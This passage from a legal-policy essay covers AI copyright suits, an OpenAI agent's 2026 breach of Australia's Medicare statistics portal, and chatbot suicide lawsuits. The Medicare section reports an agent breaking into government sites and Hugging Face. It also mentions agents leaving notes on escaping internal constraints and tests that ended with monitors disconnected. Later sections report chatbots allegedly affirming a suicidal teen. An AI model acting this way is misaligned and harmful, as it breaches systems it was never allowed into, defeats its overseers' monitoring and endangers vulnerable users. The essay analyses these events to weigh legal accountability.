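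### About a hundred suits and three rulings

Plaintiffs have filed new suits much faster than courts have decided them. *Updated World Map of Copyright Suits v. AI* (2025), published in September 2025 by the tracking site ChatGPT Is Eating the World, listed 49 US copyright suits against AI companies. The site's count had reached 97 by late March 2026, and Wilf-Townsend cites a count of 105 in May. At the end of July, Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, listed only three US rulings on whether training an AI system was fair use.

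| Case | Suit filed | Fair use ruling | Was the training fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | 2020 | February 2025, upheld September 2026 | No |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | 2023 | June 2025 | Yes, on the evidence presented |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | August 2024 | June 2025 | Yes, but keeping a library of pirated books was not |

Of the three cases, only *Ross* has produced an appeal ruling on fair use. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, commissioned about 25,000 memos to train its search engine. The memo writers took many of their questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes. The appeals court agreed, and Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no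 more than an ordinary copyright case".

Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, reads the decision as a warning to the larger developers. It may be one, but Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, had pointed out beforehand how much the facts differed from those in the larger developers' cases. Ross's system wrote no new text, the headnotes were not very creative, and the product competed directly with Westlaw.

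A suit over song lyrics shows why plaintiffs struggle to get faster relief. Music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 and asked for a preliminary injunction. Judge Eumi Lee refused in March 2025, as Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters, partly because "the threshold question of fair use remains unsettled". Anthropic was not solely responsible for the slow pace of the case, since both sides agreed to postpone the summary judgment hearing. When Lee heard the arguments in October 2026, she at first seemed open to fair use, but nine days later she called Anthropic's position "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

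### How investment could influence a judge

Wilf-Townsend argues that most important legal questions about AI are close. A judge could write a plausible opinion either way on fair use, so factors other than doctrine can influence the decision. While the judge waits for more evidence, businesses build AI into their work and investors commit money on the assumption that training is lawful. These commitments, called reliance interests, grow with every month of delay, and so does the damage that an adverse ruling would do. Judges rarely want to cause an economic crisis, so he concludes that delay has "loaded the dice" by making them less likely to rule against the industry.

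By his figures, the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026 would rank 25th among the world's economies, between Sweden and Argentina. He also reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $4 billion to $9 billion in the second half of 2025, and then to nearly $20 billion in the first three months of 2026. He expects the Supreme Court to avoid AI copyright cases for as long as it can. He hopes that the "training is fair use" side will win, so he is not making these points to favour authors.

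The comparison with Sweden exaggerates what a copyright ruling would put at risk. Much of that money buys data centres, which could still run other software or models trained on licensed text. A judge who found infringement also would not have to order a model deleted. Since 2006 the Supreme Court has required judges to weigh hardship and the public interest before granting a permanent injunction, so Stein could make OpenAI pay damages and let it keep using its models.

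The damages could still be large enough to make a judge hesitate, even one who doesn't believe that AI would disappear. US copyright law sets minimum statutory damages of $750 for each infringed work. If all 10.8 million articles qualified and counted as separate works, the minimum would be $8.1 billion, and the maximum for wilful infringement would be 200 times that amount.

Wilf-Townsend offers no direct evidence that any judge has hesitated for this reason, and such evidence would be hard to find because judges seldom write that they feared the consequences. But the Justice Department has now openly raised the industry's importance in the Times case. In a September 2026 brief supporting OpenAI, it argued that training has a transformative public benefit that outweighs competitive harm to publishers. Axios noted that the Trump administration has tied its economic and national security goals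 to AI infrastructure. The department's argument would have been much harder to make for a newly released chatbot.

Copyright owners and their allies also apply pressure. Harfield (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, found that most of the 52 outside briefs filed by early November supported the copyright owners. Their supporters include the Alliance itself, book publishers, record companies and the screenwriters' unions. Olson's account of a few firms defeating a scattered public does not fit this dispute very well, because the AI developers' opponents are organised and have good lawyers.

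### What Bartz v. Anthropic decided

The one large payment so far came from a case about piracy. Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 over the books it had used to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled ten months later, and Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) summarises his three main conclusions: training on the books was fair use, and so was scanning purchased books to build a permanent digital library, but building such a library from pirated copies was not.

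Alsup allowed the piracy claims to proceed toward trial and certified a class action for works downloaded from pirate sites, which exposed Anthropic to damages on a huge number of books at once. The parties then settled for $1.5 billion. According to AI Law Wiki, that is about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, and the last instalment is due in September 2027. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the deal final approval on July 20, 2026 and overruled all 53 objections (Pawlak, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, 2026). Several objectors have appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

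The settlement required a frontier developer to pay $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books. Alsup's ruling on training remains a single district court opinion that no other judge has to follow, and no appeals court will review it because the case is over. A developer that buys its books, or gathers text that is free online, can learn little from the settlement about its own legal position.

Wilf-Townsend sees the outcome as support for his argument, because Alsup imposed liability on a ground narrow enough for the industry to survive. That is possible, but Alsup may have thought, as many people would, that stealing a book is different from learning from one.

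The $1.5 billion payment was the largest copyright recovery in US history. It equaled four and a half months of Anthropic's revenue at the mid-2025 rate, but less than four weeks of revenue at the rate reached by the end of March 2026. In this case, delay helped the developer by making the payment easier to afford, whatever its effect on any judge's reasoning.

### Would a faster ruling have come out differently?

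The three rulings on training appear to fit Wilf-Townsend's theory. Meta and Anthropic, with huge businesses at stake, won on that point. Ross lost, and Sag (2025) observed in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that Ross was bankrupt and its technology niche, so hardly anyone was relying on it. But ordinary copyright doctrine also explains the pattern, because Ross copied to build a direct substitute. Three cases are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

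Judges may also favour developers because developers have the better legal argument. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) sees a consensus forming among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. The firm has represented OpenAI, so it has an interest in that view. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls such training "almost certainly fair use".

 

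EFF took that position on principle, and it worries that costly licences would leave AI to wealthy companies. The Google Books decision also predates the AI boom, so a judge could rely on it without considering anyone's investments. Alsup reached his conclusion on training within a year of the complaint, which suggests that a quick ruling can favour developers too. But his ruling came two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, when a great deal of money was already committed. No court ruled on training a large language model before the boom, so there is no earlier ruling to compare his with.

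*Kadrey v. Meta* fits the theory poorly. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025 because the thirteen authors who sued had produced no evidence of market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). Yet Contreras summarises the opinion as finding that training is usually not fair use, and that Meta won because of "poor lawyering". Chhabria also dismissed the idea that adverse rulings would stop the technology, reasoning that companies expecting to earn billions would find a way to pay. He was evidently not intimidated, although such statements are easier to make when ruling for the defendant.

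Delay has also given publishers new evidence, because developers have been buying licences while the law is unsettled. EFF puts this market at $2.5 billion, and OpenAI and Google have made deals with copyright owners including Reddit and the Wall Street Journal. Publishers would have had far fewer such contracts to cite in 2022. They can now use them to argue that paying for training data is practical and that unlicensed copying costs them sales.

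Slow courts can also hurt the companies that build or use AI. Ross announced in late 2020 that it was closing and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. The appeals court ruled almost six years later. Wilf-Townsend says health care companies, for example, may avoid AI tools because they cannot tell what they would be liable for. He adds that Anthropic would have suffered badly if its challenge to the Defense Department had moved as slowly as a copyright case, and he accepts that nobody can know in advance who will benefit from delay.

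### Ways to get an answer sooner

Wilf-Townsend wants lawmakers to rely less on private lawsuits to set basic rules. Agencies could write and enforce regulations, and competent outside auditors could check that companies follow them. A statute could set a clear rule for liability or create a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which a developer knows it is not liable. For training data, the condition might be paying into a licensing fund or leaving out the work of anyone who objects.

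Copyright would be a difficult place to start. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026), the US Copyright Office said in May 2025 that some training may be fair use and some may not. The Office's view does not bind the courts. Congress would have to give an agency the power to settle the question or write a safe harbour itself, and developers and publishers would both lobby hard over the wording.

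Speeding up these cases looks more achievable, since judges already have some of the tools to do it. In the Ross case, the trial judge agreed to both parties' request to send the fair use question to the appeals court before the rest of the case was finished. Even so, the appeals court ruled 19 months after he did. Wilf-Townsend also urges judges to reconsider the value of further fact-finding when the technology is changing so quickly.

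*Kadrey* shows the risk in that advice. The authors lost because they lacked evidence about the market, and the Times and OpenAI have spent so long fighting partly over that kind of evidence. If Stein had cut discovery short in 2024, he might have settled the law two years sooner, but with too little evidence in the record for the publishers to win.

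## The OpenAI agent that breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal

The copyright suits have been slow partly because the two sides are still fighting over evidence. OpenAI, however, has disputed very little about how one of its AI agents broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, and it has apologised more than once. The case is therefore a good test of what the law can do to a developer that admits the main facts.

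The agent hacked the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that supplies figures on Australia's national health insurance scheme. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026), this was the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website.

### What the agent reached

The fullest public account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released to parliament on 23 November. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. At some time between four and five in the morning on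 19 June, eastern Australian time, it broke into the Medicare portal instead. (It was still 18 June in California, which probably explains why some accounts give that date.)

The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted data or left itself a way to regain access.

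This description is probably right, though it relies largely on OpenAI's review of its own records, and the government has not released its full report on the incident. The portal holds mostly aggregated figures for researchers, and ministers who were publicly furious with OpenAI still called the direct effects minor.

The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that at least four Australian government websites had been breached. The premier of New South Wales said that an OpenAI bot had also accessed a research database belonging to the state's crime statistics bureau.

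### Ninety-seven days from breach to announcement

Australians learned of the breach on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it. OpenAI was responsible for most of the 97-day delay before the announcement.

| Period in 2026 | Days | What happened | Who caused the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Nobody noticed the breach | Mainly OpenAI, though Services Australia missed it too |
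| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI had a record of the breach but did not tell Australia | OpenAI |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 | Services Australia found OpenAI's email and confirmed the weakness in its portal | Services Australia, and OpenAI's choice of inbox |
| 15 to 19 September | 4 | Word reached the prime minister's office | The government |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 | The government prepared its announcement | The government |

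OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI then searched what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for similar behaviour, and only then found the breach. A search on that scale takes time, but OpenAI could have avoided much of the delay by watching the agent in June. Services Australia could also have noticed the break-in, which happened on its own server, but missed it for 83 days.

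The 29-day delay is harder to excuse. OpenAI knew by 12 August which website its agent had entered and who ran it. Its security team eventually emailed an address that Services Australia provides for cybersecurity tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 am on a Thursday, and the agency's staff didn't see it until their daily inbox check almost 36 hours later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary committee that his colleagues had seen the matter as technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He conceded that they should have gone directly to government officials (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

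Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same committee that his company would have reported such a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". As a rival, Anthropic has an incentive to say this, but the standard is reasonable because OpenAI did not need to finish its investigation before sending a short warning.

The government's 14 days look less bad because Services Australia confirmed the weakness within three working days of finding the email, and its staff were already working on repairs by then. It was slower to pass the news on. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office heard nothing until nine days after OpenAI wrote.

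### How far the case got through the five steps

Of the five steps between a rule and a remedy, detection was the clearest failure. Attribution, the step that most worries scholars of AI liability, was easy only because OpenAI volunteered the information. Without OpenAI's email, Services Australia might have found traces of an intruder but been unable to identify it, much like the hotel that had only an internet address.

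Tracing the Hugging Face intrusion also depended on the developer's records. According to an August letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other US states, OpenAI worked out that its own agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the attack itself and reported it to the FBI.

The Australian government was also willing to act. Unlike the hotel, it has its own police, prosecutors and lawyers, and its prime minister was angry. It could in theory sue OpenAI for negligence, though a court could award little beyond the cost of investigating and repairing the portal. Most of the debate has been about criminal law, but it is doubtful that any criminal law covers what OpenAI did.

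### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The obvious offence is in section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, which prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data, meaning data protected by access controls. A prosecutor must prove that the defendant caused the access, intended to cause it, and knew it was unauthorised.

Causation is the easiest of these to prove. Under the Code, a person causes access if their conduct substantially contributes to it. OpenAI's staff built the agent, removed or left out its usual safeguards, and ran it with an internet connection.

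Intention is much harder to prove. A defendant intends a result by meaning to bring it about or being aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Nobody has suggested that an OpenAI employee wanted to hack Medicare, so the prosecutor would have to prove that someone knew the agent would break into websites in the ordinary course of events, not just that it might.

That lesser state of mind is recklessness, which under the Code means being aware of a substantial risk and taking it when the known circumstances make doing so unjustifiable. A prosecutor might well be able to show this. The American attorneys general, citing press reports, listed warning signs before the Hugging Face attack: an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, some tests had ended with monitoring systems disconnected, and employees had struggled to keep up with evaluation data.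 The prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI knew of such signs before 19 June.

But recklessness is not enough under section 478.1. A more serious offence, in section 477.2, covers people who alter data and are reckless about whether this will impair a computer or the data in it. The defendant must also know that the alteration is unauthorised. The agent's test file was arguably an alteration, but it does not seem to have impaired anything.

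#### Can a company be guilty if no employee intended the access?

Under the Code, a court can convict a company of any offence, including one that carries a prison sentence. The company is responsible for what its employees, agents and officers do within the scope of their work. An AI agent is almost certainly not an agent in this sense, because it is not a legal person, so the prosecutor would have to rely on the conduct of the people who built and ran it.

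A prosecutor can attribute intention or knowledge to the company in four ways:

- by showing that the board of directors authorised or permitted the offence;
- by showing that a senior manager did so, unless the company proves that it took proper care to prevent it;
- by showing that the company's culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence;
- by showing that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law in question.

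Parliament included the two culture provisions to reach companies whose leaders never ordered an offence. On a broad reading, they would allow a court to convict OpenAI for tolerating agents that ignored access controls, even if no employee intended a break-in. But the provisions apply to a company that authorised or permitted an offence, and OpenAI's lawyers would have a good argument that if no person decided to break in, there may have been no offence to permit. Australian courts have rarely interpreted the culture provisions, let alone applied them to AI agents.

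Negligence would be easier to prove, but it is not enough for any of the Code's main hacking offences. The Code lets a court add together the failings of many employees and find the company negligent as a whole, even if no individual employee was. This rule would suit an AI developer in which one team trains the agent, another sets up the tests and a third is supposed to monitor it.

#### Does the law reach conduct in California?

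OpenAI's location abroad is a smaller obstacle. The Code's computer offences apply to conduct entirely abroad if a result of it occurs in Australia, and reading files on an Australian government server should qualify. A foreign defendant can escape liability if its own country has no corresponding offence, but the United States has a similar law in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Australia's attorney-general would have to consent to the prosecution. OpenAI would probably defend itself in court, since it wants to do business in Australia.

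The fine for a conviction would be small for OpenAI. The maximum sentence under section 478.1 is two years in prison, which the general sentencing rules convert to a fine of at most A$198,000 for a company, at the rates that applied in June 2026. OpenAI has been spending more than US$500,000 a day reviewing its agents' attacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026). Any deterrent effect would have to come from the embarrassment of a criminal record and the trouble it might cause with government contracts.

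### Experts disagree about charges

Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the University of New South Wales' AI Institute, wants OpenAI prosecuted and its officers held accountable. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), he called the company's cybersecurity "woeful" and said it could have prevented the hack by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Walsh is unlikely to be criticizing OpenAI out of mere hostility, since his university has a sponsorship agreement with the company. Dana McKay, an associate dean at RMIT University's computing school, warned that letting the hack go unchallenged would set a poor precedent. She thought it disingenuous to call the models "misaligned" (pursuing goals their developers did not intend), because developers build them to overcome obstacles.

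Blaine Hattie, a lawyer at Sutton Laurence King Lawyers, was more doubtful. He would not say whether OpenAI had committed an offence, but he considered AI agents a poor fit for the offence of unauthorised access. An agent cannot have intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor must prove that the company behind it did. Hattie thought this would be very difficult when an agent does things its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

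Walsh and Hattie could both be right, because a court might agree with Walsh that OpenAI was careless and still acquit. Walsh also told The Straits Times that "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking", but a human hacker knows what he is doing, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that OpenAI did. McKay's argument may be more useful in court. If OpenAI trained its agents to get past obstacles and knew that they treated access controls as obstacles, a break-in begins to look like something that would happen in the ordinary course of events. The prosecutor would need internal documents to prove how OpenAI trained the agents and what it knew.

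Each new incident also makes it harder for a developer to claim it didn't know the risk. OpenAI now knows that its agents have broken into outside systems while doing ordinary research tasks. If another one does so next year under the same conditions, prosecutors will have a much stronger argument that the company knew this could happen.

### Apologies, but no known charges

OpenAI published its first apology on 28 September, four days after Albanese's announcement. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. It also promised money for cyber defences and a local task force.

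Kwon flew to Sydney to apologise in person on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) lists the changes Kwon announced. OpenAI will notify affected parties immediately and keep them informed, monitor its models more closely during training, and check its agents' tests as far back as November 2025 for other breaches. Kwon also described a system for intervening at once when an agent proves capable of unauthorised actions. These measures are sensible and address both of OpenAI's delays, but they are voluntary, so OpenAI could drop them without breaking any law.

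When Albanese announced the breach, he said there would "obviously be legal consequences". He also said that an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). On 10 November, a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and Albanese did not answer directly. At the start of December, Information Age described the incident's results as a task force, a rapid review by government agencies and more momentum for AI legislation, but mentioned no charge or penalty. Police and regulators may still be investigating, since they often say nothing until they have finished.

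Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, has argued that existing rules deserve more attention. White quotes her concern that AI companies calling for new regulation "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already". Kind considers cybersecurity rules directly relevant to frontier developers. Her argument resembles Dickinson's objection that old laws usually cover new technology. It is less useful in the Medicare case, because privacy law protects personal information and OpenAI's agent apparently took none.

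Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also entered outside companies' systems during tests in 2026, and it is unclear whether any of the three developers has faced legal consequences. OpenAI has received a formal warning over Hugging Face. In the letter, dated 3 August, signatories led by the Iowa Attorney General told OpenAI that it may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, and demanded that it stop certain hacking evaluations. They also asked OpenAI to preserve records of any earlier intrusion by its agents, a request broad enough to cover the Medicare breach, though the letter does not mention it. The letter imposes no penalty, but a court could punish OpenAI for destroying evidence if a lawsuit followed.

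### Australia's planned AI law

The Australian government was preparing national standards for AI and data centres before it learned of the breach, and it expects to legislate in 2027. On 10 November ministers announced a tougher version, described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A dedicated AI safety regulator would be able to impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach mandatory safety and security duties, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the checks.

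The government also published 18 recommendations from its rapid review and accepted all of them. One is to consider reforming the criminal law, possibly through a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

This offence would address the weakness that Hattie identified. The prosecutor could ask whether OpenAI's employees had taken reasonable precautions rather than what they had intended, and Walsh's remark about unplugging the computer would become relevant evidence. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. The offence's reach would depend heavily on how the statute defined harm, because a court might hesitate to apply it to a break-in that hurt nobody. The recommendation asks the government only to consider the idea, so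 accepting it does not commit ministers to creating the offence.

Mandatory reporting would have shortened only one of OpenAI's delays. The Straits Times mentioned a possible duty for AI companies to report breaches, similar to Australian rules that give firms 72 hours to disclose an intrusion. If the 72 hours had started on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and it could give companies a reason not to look. Ramakrishnan similarly warns that liability discourages developers from investigating their own models. Parliament could reduce this problem by also requiring developers to monitor their agents and keep usable logs.

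The new regulator will need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies it will supervise. The Australian Computer Society reasonably asked where the government would find people to test models and investigate serious incidents, though the society represents technology workers, who would benefit from the hiring.

The law will probably come too late to affect OpenAI's liability for the Medicare breach, because legislatures rarely apply new criminal offences to past conduct. If parliament passes the bill in 2027, the legal lag will still be short compared with the copyright cases. Public scandal evidently helps to speed up legislation, as Culpepper's theory of business power predicts.

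### Did OpenAI influence the response?

OpenAI had good access to the Australian government well before the breach. A Department of Finance *Ministerial Meeting Brief*, apparently from September 2025, prepared Gallagher, the minister who later released the Medicare emails, for a meeting with Kwon, the executive who later apologised. OpenAI had requested the meeting to discuss AI projects and investment.

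The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet holds a document that appears to be an OpenAI pitch. It offers to help countries build data centres, give their citizens a customised ChatGPT and raise a start-up fund. In December 2025, OpenAI shared draft press material with officials the day before it announced its Australian plans, according to emails from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026).

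Companies often court governments in this way before a large investment, and none of these documents concerns the breach. The documents show that OpenAI had the means to influence the government's response, but Carpenter and Moss's test for capture also requires evidence that the industry's actions moved policy in its favour. So far Australian policy has mostly moved the other way. Albanese publicly rebuked OpenAI, and his government released embarrassing emails and promised a regulator that could impose penalties. It had also refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from copyright law when they train models.

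OpenAI also needed Australia's cooperation. In December 2025 it partnered with an Australian company, NextDC, on a 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney, and by late September the project still lacked state approval. The government has its own reasons to stay friendly, since economists expect Australia's data-centre boom to be worth A$150 billion by 2030. But the pending approval gave it leverage over OpenAI that it would lose once the data centre was running and hospitals and offices relied on it. This fits the feedback argument and suggests that the dispute came at a convenient time for Australia.

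The company's one advantage was information. In the emails, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Officials also relied on OpenAI to tell them what the agent had done and to review whether its agents had entered any other Australian websites. This kind of dependence can lead to information capture, although there is no sign that OpenAI used it to extract a concession.

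OpenAI supports at least part of the planned law. Kwon told the committee that it would back tighter safety rules, including mandatory reporting of breaches. On 10 September, the day Services Australia received the email, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company was also seeking compulsory incident reporting in the United States. Supporting such a duty is a small concession now that OpenAI has promised to report breaches immediately. A "failure to prevent" offence could burden it far more, and its lobbying on the wording of that offence would be a better test of its influence.

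Pressure could also come from Washington. Australia's ban on social media for children under 16 and its levies on platforms that carry news have already angered the Trump administration. Johanna Weaver, a former Australian cyber negotiator at the United Nations, told The Straits Times that the American reaction to new AI rules was an open question. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, thought the government either did not expect retaliation or had decided that voters' concerns mattered more. His second explanation is easy to believe, because an August survey, taken before the public knew about the breach, found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

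## Lawsuits over chatbot-related deaths and proposals to limit liability

OpenAI's agent apparently hurt nobody when it broke into the Medicare portal, so a civil court would have little to compensate. But in the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, someone has died, the family knows which company made the chatbot, and the chat history records what it wrote. The companies deny legal responsibility, and American courts have been considering the question since October 2024.

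### What a bereaved family must prove

Most families sue for both negligence and product liability. A negligence claim requires a duty, a breach of that duty, causation and a loss the law compensates. A product liability claim requires a defect in the product's design or warnings instead of a breach.

Plaintiffs can have trouble establishing that a chatbot company owed a duty, because American law does not usually require one person to prevent another's suicide or crime. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI similarly argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence is weaker when a child has told the chatbot that he wants to die and the company already knew that such conversations happen.

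A defect is harder to describe in an AI system than in a power saw, where an engineer can point to a missing guard. No employee wrote the sentence that a chatbot sent to a teenager, yet in many states the plaintiff must show that a safer design was feasible. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote of such systems that "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level" why they make the choices they do. The article suggests that these systems may not fit the usual analysis of design defects.

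That problem is probably smaller than it sounds, because the family only needs to identify a safer version of the chatbot, not trace one sentence to its origin. A petition filed with the Superior Court of California's *Order re* (2026) lists features of ChatGPT that people at OpenAI chose, including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, and a tendency to affirm whatever the user feels. A developer could shorten the memory or make the chatbot stop a conversation about suicide, and a jury could judge whether the developer should have done so.

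Causation may be the hardest element to prove. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the link between a defendant's negligence and the death, though they have made exceptions. Many chatbot users who die by suicide were also in distress before they started using the app. Chat histories can help families show the chatbot's role, and few families in older cases had a written record like this, but the company can also use the chats in its defense.

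Damage is the easiest element to prove when someone has died. It is harder to prove for several of the California plaintiffs, who are alive and say that ChatGPT damaged their mental health, because courts have long been cautious about emotional injury without physical harm.

### Whether a chatbot is a product, a service or speech

Strict product liability normally applies only to products. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in filings as "a software-based service", and Google has argued in another case that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suited to product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*. Judges disagreed about this in the social media cases. In 2023 one California judge called Facebook "more akin to a service than a product", while a federal judge decided to examine each feature separately.

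In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway took the second approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a 14-year-old's death. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she held the Character.AI app to be a product where the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". This distinction is sensible for an age check or a parental control, but it is harder to apply to flattery, which is a design choice that reaches the user only as words.

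The chatbot's words may be protected speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Character Technologies, the start-up behind the app, argued that courts had consistently dismissed suits blaming media companies for speech that allegedly led to suicide or homicide. AEI, a Washington think tank, says "a mountain of case-law precedent" supports this argument. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. Conway let the company assert its users' rights, but wrote that it had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", according to Courthouse News. She was "not prepared to hold" that they were speech.

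*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by the free-speech group FIRE, criticises this analysis as cursory. The criticism has some merit, because people read chatbot output for information and ideas, much as they do books. But even if the output is speech, a court could hold a company liable for giving a child the app without a safety check.

Developers may also invoke Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. It fits chatbots poorly because the developer's own model writes the reply. The reply isn't a third party's post in the ordinary sense, even if, as a developer could argue, the user's prompts shaped it or the model drew on text by others. Plaintiffs further reduce the risk that Section 230 will block their claims by challenging design features rather than particular messages, as they have done with social media.

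### Garcia v. Character Technologies, from death to settlement

Sewell Setzer III of Florida began using Character.AI, an app that lets users talk with invented characters, shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. According to Tech Justice Law, which represents his parents, characters sent him romantic messages, and the app failed to activate meaningful safeguards when he expressed suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide in February 2024.

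His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google eight months later. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Garcia included Google because she alleged that the underlying model began there and that Google helped integrate its technology into the app. Conway let her argue that Google had made a component of the product. This mattered because Google can pay a large award that a start-up may be unable to pay.

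Conway allowed most of the case to proceed on May 21, 2025, seven months after Garcia filed it. A spokesperson for Character Technologies responded that "the law takes time to adapt to new technology", which is an unusually direct statement of the pacing problem from a defendant. In this case the law adapted fairly quickly, because Conway applied ordinary negligence and product liability law without waiting for a chatbot statute, as Dickinson would expect.

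Conway's ruling decided only that Garcia could try to prove her claims. The defendants had no automatic right to appeal it immediately, and in July 2025 Conway refused to certify an appeal. The two sides settled before trial. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a court filing of January 7, 2026 covered all the defendants and that they also settled four other cases. The court then dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. That period ended in April, and the case appears to be over.

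#### Compensation without a precedent

A settlement is a contract in which the defendant pays and the plaintiff drops the claim, usually without the defendant admitting fault. It can spare a family a trial and years of appeals on an unresolved constitutional question. Garcia, for example, might have won before a jury and then lost the verdict on First Amendment grounds two years later.

But no jury decided whether Character.AI was defective or caused her son's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's views on products and speech. Other judges can cite her ruling, but they don't have to follow it. *Bartz* ended similarly, with a large payment to authors and no appeals court ruling on training.

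Companies that expect many similar lawsuits have more reason to settle than a single family's damages would suggest. A loss on appeal would make every later claim more expensive, whereas the next family can learn very little from a confidential payment about what its own case is worth. Miller (2026), in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, contrasts the two companies' decision to settle with that of the social media companies then preparing for trial. The settlement provided accountability, at least for Garcia, but the public learned less from it than it would have from a verdict.

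### Raine v. OpenAI, still waiting for a trial

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old California high school student, died by suicide in spring 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26 in the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They said ChatGPT had isolated him from the people he loved and become his "suicide coach".

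OpenAI replied in November that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company mainly argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

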